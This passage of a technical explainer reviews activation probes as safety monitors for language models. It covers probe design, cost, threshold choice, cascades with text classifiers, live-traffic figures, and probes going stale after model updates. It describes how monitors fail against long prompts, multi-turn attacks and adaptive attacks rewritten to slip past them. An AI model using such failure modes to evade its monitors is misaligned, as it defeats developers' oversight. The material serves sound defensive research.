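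They trained probes of up to the fifth degree to detect harmful prompts, using a dataset with about 87,000 training examples. The table gives F1 as a percentage on the dataset's separate test set. The bilinear probe uses only products of pairs.

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
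| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

On the test set, the polynomial probe scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear one. Its advantage on Qwen3 had been 1.85 points on held-out examples from the training set, but almost none of that remained on the test set. All the probes scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on the held-out examples, so the change of data mattered far more than the type of probe. The polynomial probe's gains were larger for some categories of harm, up to 10% in accuracy on certain models. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test small datasets, where they expect more overfitting.

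A polynomial probe is also hard to interpret, even though its formula lets us calculate exactly how much each pair of entries contributed to a score. The second-degree probe on Gemma scored a request to build a nuclear bomb at 18.11, but some of the most influential pairs added only 0.005 each.

Group penalties could keep the list of variables short while allowing curves. The analyst replaces each candidate variable xⱼ with a set of basis functions φ, such as xⱼ and xⱼ², or a row of bumps that each cover part of its range. The probe is then

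f(x) = Σⱼ Σ_b βⱼ,b φ_b(xⱼ)

with the penalty λ Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖, where βⱼ is the list of coefficients for variable j. As in the multi-task lasso, the penalty keeps or drops each list as a whole, so a variable stays if any curve through it helps. The cost is more columns. Five basis functions for each of 16,384 latents give 81,920.

This form solves the two-circles problem because r² is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. The form can't represent the interaction between a claim's truth and the model's agreement, which needs a basis function of both variables. Including every pair of 16,384 latents would add 134 million groups. Oldfield and colleagues suggest polynomials of SAE latents and limits on the number of interactions as future work, but didn't test either.

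SAE tiles can serve as basis functions. No linear probe in the plane of the circle can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, but if the SAE has one latent for each day of the week, a linear probe on the latents can do so by giving those three positive weights, because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear. If researchers can find the group of tiles, they can apply a group penalty to it and keep or drop the curve as one variable.

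### When the probe does the work

The more flexible a probe is, the weaker its success is as evidence about the network. Suppose an early layer stores the numbers 17 and 25 but hasn't added them. A neural network trained as a probe on that layer could learn to add them and output 42, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the layer had computed the sum.

Interventions don't automatically solve this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines tests in which researchers learn a map from a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With nonlinear maps, these swaps gave the predicted output more than 80% of the time even in untrained networks with random weights. Without limits on the map, a successful test is therefore weak evidence of what the network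 computes. But if researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

A useful control is to fit the same probe to a randomly initialised copy of the network. If a nonlinear probe does equally well there, the probe itself may be computing the property from the input. It can still work as an alarm, which only has to classify the input correctly. But its accuracy is poor evidence that training created the signal, and a change in its score between checkpoints is hard to interpret.

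### The case for linear signals

Garg and colleagues quote a reason from *Toy Models of Superposition* to expect useful features to be linear. A neuron in the next layer first multiplies the activation by its weights, so it can pick out a linear feature in one step. A nonlinear feature would take more steps to use. Training therefore puts some pressure on a network that computes an interaction such as x₁x₂ to write the result along its own direction, where a linear probe on a later layer could read it.

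Circular features are consistent with this argument. Chris Olah discussed multidimensional features in Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024). As Csordás and colleagues summarise his view, it matters more that networks represent features as directions than that each feature has only one dimension. Onion representations are a counterexample, but the evidence for them comes from small networks trained on one artificial task.

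The capacity result by Garg and colleagues also supports linear signals, because it means that a network doesn't need nonlinear codes just to store more features than it has dimensions. Nonlinear reading does cope better when many features are active together. If a layer stores m features as a sum of directions and at most k are active at once, the dimensions needed are roughly:

| Method of reading | Dimensions needed |
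|---|---|
| Linear | k² log m |
| Any method | k log(m/k) |

Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of active features doubles the dimensions that the best nonlinear method needs but quadruples the dimensions that a linear probe needs. The nonlinear method searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation, much as the lasso does. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe narrows this gap only slightly.

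These limits on what a layer could store don't show which encoding a network will learn. Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also must fit a very large number of features into a relatively small residual stream, so the pressure that produced onion representations in small networks could exist there too. At least for detecting harmful prompts, though, nonlinear probes have performed only slightly better than linear ones.

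## How well do probes work on real traffic?

For Oldfield and colleagues' probes, a change of data mattered more than the type of probe. Such changes are constant in deployment, even if the model's weights stay fixed, because users send longer texts, whole codebases and requests unlike anything in the probe's training data.

### Why probes are cheap

A language model already computes its activations when it writes a response. A probe only multiplies them by a few vectors, whereas a separate monitoring model has to process the whole conversation again. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated the difference in computation for a probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries. Per token, they counted 2 × 8,192 operations for the probe and about two operations per parameter for a monitoring model.

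| Monitor | Operations per token | Cost relative to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted probe | 16,384 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion | 120,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 980,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 8.5 million |

The paper's stated saving of six orders of magnitude therefore fits a monitor with about 8 billion parameters.

Probes that read every layer also need little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a 4-billion-parameter monitor. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 entries each. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers with 5,376 entries each for this model, so the probe would need about 667,000 operations, which is still only about 1/12,000 of what the monitor needs.

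The saving depends on already having the activations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that it therefore applies to a developer monitoring its own model, but not to an outside auditor. The estimates also leave out the cost of labelling data and training the probe.

### Rare harm and the choice of threshold

Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest:

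true alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though these rates correspond to an excellent AUROC of about 0.995 if the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with the same spread. Raising the threshold until half of the alarms are real would leave about 36 true alarms and 36 false ones, so the probe would miss about 64 of the 100 harmful requests.

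AUROC hides this problem because it is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Two probes with almost the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at the thresholds a monitor could use. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that a probe catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

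### Training on synthetic conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's response could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then messages that people in those situations might send. In one pair, a coastal town needs evidence against a chemical plant that is polluting the sea, while a teacher wants to revive interest in a school composting project. The dataset has about 8,000 messages in four languages, with a range of lengths and tones.

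GPT-4o also scored how high the stakes were in each message, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases. To find words that predicted the label, they trained a bag-of-words classifier, which was 88.9% accurate on the training data. "Crisis" was a strong sign of high stakes and "whiskers" of low stakes. They then removed messages containing the most predictive words.

They then tested the probes on six external datasets, including medical reports, conversations with tool use, mental health posts and harmful requests in several languages. The attention-weighted probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to classify the same texts did better, although the paper gives its average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words.

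At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language model caught 55%. At these rates, the probe in the million-request example would produce 43 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Real traffic would probably be harder, because the researchers removed ambiguous texts from the test sets too. They conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms affect users directly.

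Individual words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without "emergency". It also gave a harmful request a lower score when that request came after one for a holiday itinerary. On the mental health posts, the probe did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers don't know why.

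Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the average AUROC, and with more, the probe overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Synthetic data remained useful even with 256 target examples. A developer could therefore train a probe on synthetic data first, then refine it with a small labelled sample of its own traffic.

### Why long prompts defeat a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The researchers trained the probes on activations from halfway up the model, using 3,175 examples. Only 41 of these were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and none were long prompts, although some test prompts contained hundreds of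 thousands of tokens of code.

A probe that averages its token scores missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

Learned attention weights didn't solve the problem, and a probe with such weights missed 88%. Suppose each harmful token has 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt with 1,000 harmless tokens, the 100 harmful tokens have 94% of the total weight. With 900,000 harmless tokens, they have only 1.6%. (The paper's text says that attention-weighted probes flag too many long prompts, but in its results the probe flagged no harmless ones and missed most attacks.)

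Taking a maximum avoids this dilution. In the researchers' MultiMax probe, a small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a vector yₜ. Several heads, each with its own learned vector vₕ, then score every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

s = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ)

A longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. A 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

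The design that the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise. For each window of ten consecutive tokens, each head computes an attention-weighted average,

aₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the head's score for token j and αⱼ is the token's weight. The probe then takes the maximum over all windows. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage, but a single odd token usually has less influence than it would on a plain maximum.

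### Better data or a better design?

The table shows error rates in percent for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the same texts. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data.

| | Mean, linear | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | MultiMax | Windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | |
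| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Questions about security | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long prompts | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
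| Adaptive attacks | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

Either broader training data or a better design was enough to fix the failure on long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention-weighted probe's miss rate from 88% to 1.3%. But the long prompts' activations didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, which made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe had a miss rate of 3% without any training on long prompts.

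The probe's design also made most of the difference on known jailbreaks, where the averaging linear probe missed 70% and the attention-weighted probe missed 2.4%. Design seems to matter less when the training and test examples come from the same source. On public datasets of that kind, the ordinary attention-weighted probe did about as well as any of the new designs.

Neither remedy worked well against multi-turn attacks or adaptive attacks, which attackers rewrite to get past the monitor. Every probe in the table missed at least a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and at least a third of the adaptive ones. A MultiMax variant not in the table missed only 3% and 4%, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much adding more of them would help.

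The researchers combined each classifier's error rates into one score, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. They write that their best design outperformed every language model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error in their detailed results, at 2.04%, compared with 2.50% for the best probe trained only on short prompts. (The published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5, but Flash comes first either way.) The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the safest conclusion is that good probes came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

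### Cascades

The windowed probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. That would be about 7,000 false alarms in a million requests, too many for a system that refuses whatever the probe flags. A cascade instead uses the probe to decide which requests deserve a more expensive check. With two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the rule is:

- If the probe's score is at most τ₁, let the request through.
- If it is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask a language model to decide.
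- If it is at least τ₂, flag the request.

A simpler version has only one threshold and sends everything above it to the second stage. If the probe in the million-request example sends on 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, the second stage examines 50,090 requests. If the second stage flags 90 of the 95 harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 90 true alarms and about 50 false ones. If it instead flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 500 false alarms. The higher rate may be more realistic, because the probe sends on the harmless requests that look most suspicious. The second stage can't catch the five harmful requests that the probe didn't send on.

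Kramár and colleagues found a lower error when they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second stage after the probe than when they used either alone. Sending more requests to Flash beyond a certain point raised the error again, because Flash is not always more accurate than the probe. They put the cost of the cascade at about one fiftieth of running Flash on every request. The saving is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the share of requests sent to Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

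McKenzie and colleagues tried a different rule, which sends the texts with scores closest to the median to a second classifier and averages the two classifiers' scores. With this rule, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the texts worked as well as using it alone on all of them. But half of their test texts were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between high-stakes texts and the rest. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is plainly harmless, and the rule would waste the second classifier on easy cases. The researchers advise against using the rule in deployment.

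Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which design Google deployed, and the error rates above come from test sets, not the live system. Their probes read only the user's prompts, so the results don't show whether a probe could stop a harmful response partway through.

### Anthropic's probe on live traffic

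Anthropic has published figures from live traffic for a system that screens for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's probe takes input from all layers of Claude while the model generates text.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a perfectly harmless passage, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that passage a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by the probe's own smoothed score zₜ:

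loss = Σ wₜ · loss(t), with wₜ proportional to exp(zₜ)

A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score later. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets a large weight and a large penalty, which discourages false alarms.

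When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because their errors overlap less than those of two separate text classifiers. The probe also flags harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier does, and the second stage can correct this.

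For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored live requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares this system with earlier versions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
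|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe's clearest benefit was cutting the cascade's cost to an eighth. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version.

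The evidence that the new system refuses fewer harmless requests is weaker. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this compares it with the first published version. The later version in the table's first row already refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe had a lower refusal rate than the new system. These systems guarded different Claude models, so small differences may not mean much.

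A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If 100 of those requests were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless requests, while the paper defines it as the share of all requests refused. The two rates are nearly the same when harmful requests are this rare.

Live traffic can't show how many harmful requests a system misses, because nobody has labelled the ones it lets through. Anthropic therefore paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, and no attacker found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. But at the vulnerability rate of the cascade without a probe, that many attempts would be expected to find only 1.7 serious vulnerabilities, so finding one is consistent with no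 improvement over that cascade.

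## Why do probes fail after a model update, and what repairs them?

A probe can also fail on inputs that haven't changed, because developers fine-tune, compress or replace the model it reads. A probe is stale if researchers fitted it to an earlier version of the model and it reads the current version poorly. To separate this problem from the effects of changing inputs, researchers run the same texts through the old and new models and apply the old probe to both.

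### Three things an update can change

Take a linear probe with the score s = w·h + b and the threshold T. After an update, the model may no longer represent the property at all. It may still represent it, but along a direction that w picks up less well. Or the scores may separate the two groups as well as before, but all be higher, lower or more spread out, so that T is in the wrong place. Three measurements help to distinguish these cases:

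| What happened | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a refitted probe | False-positive rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal disappeared | Falls | Falls | Can change |
| The direction turned away from the probe | Falls | Stays high | Can change |
| The scores shifted or stretched | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

An update can do several of these at once.

### Quantisation, LoRA and QLoRA

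*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compares two common kinds of update. One is quantisation, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number only 256 and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest available value. The aim is to do this without changing the model's behaviour.

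Fine-tuning, by contrast, is meant to change behaviour. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the small addition to each weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

In Duan's experiments, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, LoRA therefore trains about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. A developer can keep BA separate while the model runs or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the same kind of addition on top of quantised weights, here 4-bit.

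Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether the stakes are high, whether a text contains personal information, and whether a prompt that sounds dangerous really is. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different subsets of the data. With twelve updates, there were 2,880 possible combinations of model, property, update, layer and training subset, but three kinds of quantisation weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520.

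Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05. A probe counted as unusable if its AUROC was below 0.70 after the update. All the probes had started at 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
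| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

LoRA fine-tuning damaged probes almost equally whether its update was kept separate or merged into the model's weights, so the cause is the weight change itself, not how the update is applied when the model runs.

Differences in training data may explain why probes did worse after QLoRA than after LoRA in Duan's tests, which used three sets of data for LoRA (general instructions, safety and privacy) but only safety data for QLoRA. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the same refusal data with both methods. Ordinary probes lost about as much AUROC with QLoRA (4.8 to 9.8 points out of 100) as with LoRA (5.1 to 9.7).

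The 2,520 cells also cover only 21 combinations of model and update, so they are far from independent, and the percentages could be quite different for other models or training data.

### Which probes are most fragile?

The four kinds of probe differed as much as the updates did:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
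| Harmful request | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Dangerous-sounding prompts | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained property that fine-tuning displaces easily, and notes that two of the seven updates directly trained the models to change how they handle text containing personal information.

AUROC's low sensitivity near 1 may also partly explain why the probes with the lowest starting AUROC had the most large drops. If scores are normally distributed, moving the two groups' mean scores 10% closer together lowers an AUROC of 0.848 by about 0.025 but an AUROC of 0.993 by less than 0.01. The best probes can therefore lose considerable separation without crossing the 0.05 threshold for a large drop. For the high-stakes probe, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median drop in the share of high-stakes texts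 caught at a 1% false-positive rate was 12 percentage points.

### Does the signal survive?

Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cells and measured how much of the lost AUROC they recovered. For example, if AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and a new probe reaches 0.948, the recovery is 0.98. The median recovery was 0.981, so in most cases the model still represented the property and the old probe was using the wrong direction.

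The labels in these tests describe the prompts, so the result doesn't show that the updated model responds to harmful requests as it did before.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A probe can fail seriously even when its AUROC stays steady, as in the earlier example with nine inputs, where an update added 2 to every score. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probes or thresholds. They ran 18 tests across 16 such updates, using two datasets for each of two updates and one for each of the rest.

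No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. Yet the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. The table shows this case and five others.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
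|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to Instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

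(The multipliers are averages over many random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first isn't exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

The last row shows the more dangerous failure. After the update, the probe missed most harmful prompts but raised fewer false alarms, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

Updates that started from a base model did the most damage. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in that group, compared with two of nine in the other group, where nearly all the updates were from one fine-tuned version to another. The four DPO and reinforcement learning steps in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open model, changed the rate by at most 22%. This fits the earlier finding that a direction in Olmo 3 barely turned after SFT. But Shire and Kim also gave the models in the first group plain text and most of those in the second a chat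 format, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why AUROC misses the failure

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold now flags every harmless prompt that used to score above 1.33, which is about 9% of them.

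| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.983 |

The third row is close to the change between the two Instruct versions of Mistral. With a shift of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.3, the probe would flag 15% of harmless prompts, as in the update from Mistral's base model.

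Shifts and stretches explain most of the real changes too. Shire and Kim took the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the harmless scores before each update, and the corresponding μ₁ and σ₁ afterwards, and moved every old score to

μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

In 90.5% of 63 tests at several layers, the false-positive rate calculated from these shifted and stretched scores changed by the same factor as the real rate, to within a factor of 1.5. Shifting the scores without stretching them gave a match this close in only 73% of tests. In the 22 tests where the false-positive rate had changed substantially, the figures were 77% with both adjustments and 41% with the shift alone. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change in the false-positive rate but can't forecast one.

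A very small part of the change in activations can shift a probe's scores. If an update adds the same vector v to every activation, it adds w·v to every score, so only the component of v along the probe's direction w matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA for 100 steps, once on general instructions and once on safety data. At the layer they had chosen for the probe, the average harmless activation moved 1.3 times as far with the safety data as with the general data, but about 30 times as far along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate rose to 10 times its target with the safety data and 1.4 times with the general data. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training makes the model represent harmless prompts as slightly more harmful, but they did only one training run per dataset, so this is only a possibility.

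### Why a large rotation can be harmless

In the toy network from earlier, turning the refusal direction by 64 degrees cut the old probe's reading from 3 to 1.33. In a real model, rotation can do much less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned version of each model and to a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

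The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the angle didn't predict the change in the probes' AUROC. AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on new prompts from the dataset used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source.

An old probe's AUROC falls slowly as a model update rotates the direction that separates safe from unsafe activations. If the two classes form round clouds of equal width, a rotation by an angle θ leaves the old probe with cos θ times the separation that a refitted probe would have. For 30 degrees, that is 87%, so if a refitted probe would have an AUROC of 0.93, the old one would still have 0.90.

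The probe also can't detect movement perpendicular to w. Suppose the difference between the average unsafe and safe activations is (3, 0), and the probe reads only the first entry. If an update changes the difference to (3, 1.73), the direction turns by 30 degrees, but the groups are still 3 apart in the probe's readings. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a new probe, although the angles predicted only 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation was probably of this harmless kind. (Tsatsos treats this comparison as exploratory, and it didn't hold consistently for the instruction-tuned models.)

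These results don't show that the old thresholds still worked. At the default threshold of 0, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. This is consistent with Shire and Kim's finding that scores can keep their order even when the old threshold no longer works.

### Why the AUROC results disagree

Surprisingly, small LoRA updates caused large drops in AUROC in two of these studies, while instruction tuning of whole models caused almost none in the other two. Shire and Kim compared their LoRA results with those of Duan and of Bakker and Louizos, and say they can't explain the difference.

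The choice of layer is one plausible reason. Duan reported results over six fixed layers, and most of the failures were in particular combinations of property and layer. Bakker and Louizos averaged over the same six layers. Shire and Kim used the layer where the probe worked best, as did Tsatsos. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106, or up to 0.157 when they penalized the probe's weights less.

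But this can't be the whole explanation. Duan's most stable probes and Bakker and Louizos's probes both came from XSTest, a dataset that pairs dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound similar. Duan's lost a median of 0.005 AUROC over all updates, while Bakker and Louizos's lost 0.05 to 0.08 on average after LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. A developer therefore can't tell from these studies how much a given update will affect a given probe.

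### Resetting the threshold

If an update has only shifted or stretched the probe's scores, the simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the example where every score rose by 1, this moves the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33 and restores both the false-positive rate and the share of harmful prompts caught.

The developer needs the stored prompts, not just their old scores, but doesn't need new labels. Using 1,000 stored prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests that started from a base model. Any single reset still has sampling error. With a 1% target, only ten of the 1,000 prompts should be false positives, so the true rate will typically be about 0.3 percentage points above or below the target. With 5,000 prompts, the typical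 error falls to 0.14 points.

Resetting the threshold doesn't repair the probe's ranking of prompts. After the update from Mistral's base model, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts in one dataset and 63% in the other, down from 40% and 71% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless prompts that the monitor will receive.

Resetting the probe's threshold with live traffic instead of stored prompts is riskier. A developer could choose the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. This worked when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, harmful prompts took up most of the flags that this fixed share allowed, so the threshold came out too high. On one of the two datasets, the probe then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

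Another option is to correct the probe's inputs. Many probes subtract the average of each activation entry and divide by its standard deviation, and a developer can recalculate these numbers on the new model. The texts used to recalculate them must contain the same mix of harmful and harmless examples as the original training data. In the example above, a balanced set has an average score of 1.5. If the developer recalculates the averages on harmless texts alone, the harmless scores will be centred on 1.5 instead of 0, and the old threshold will flag about 20% of them. Shire and Kim saw this error with traffic that was 1% harmful, where the false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times its target.

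### Realigning the activations

If the direction has turned away from the probe, the developer can translate the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates and keep using the old probe. This requires the activations of both models on the same texts, but no labels. A ridge map finds the matrix A and constant vector c that minimise

Σ ‖A h(new) + c − h(old)‖² + λ‖A‖²

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, the same kind of penalty as in ridge regression. A Procrustes map minimises the same error without the penalty but requires A to be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so it can't stretch or shrink the activations. In the toy network, a suitable rotation would turn the new refusal direction back to the old one and raise the probe's reading from 1.33 back to 3.

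Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. No repair was needed in 105, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. The rule for success was lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71, but typical results were much better. For personal information, realigned probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to randomly mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching each text with itself.

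Realignment can succeed as measured by AUROC and still leave the threshold in the wrong place. Shire and Kim kept the old threshold in 27 tests, which included nine LoRA updates. The false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests after a ridge map and in 13 after a Procrustes map.

One possible reason is that predictions from a ridge map usually vary less than the activations they approximate. If realignment reduced the standard deviation of the harmless scores from 1 to 0.8, a threshold of 2.33 would flag only 0.2% of them, even if they were still ranked perfectly. Shire and Kim tested this explanation and got mixed results. Whatever the reason, a developer who realigns the activations also has to check the threshold and probably reset it.

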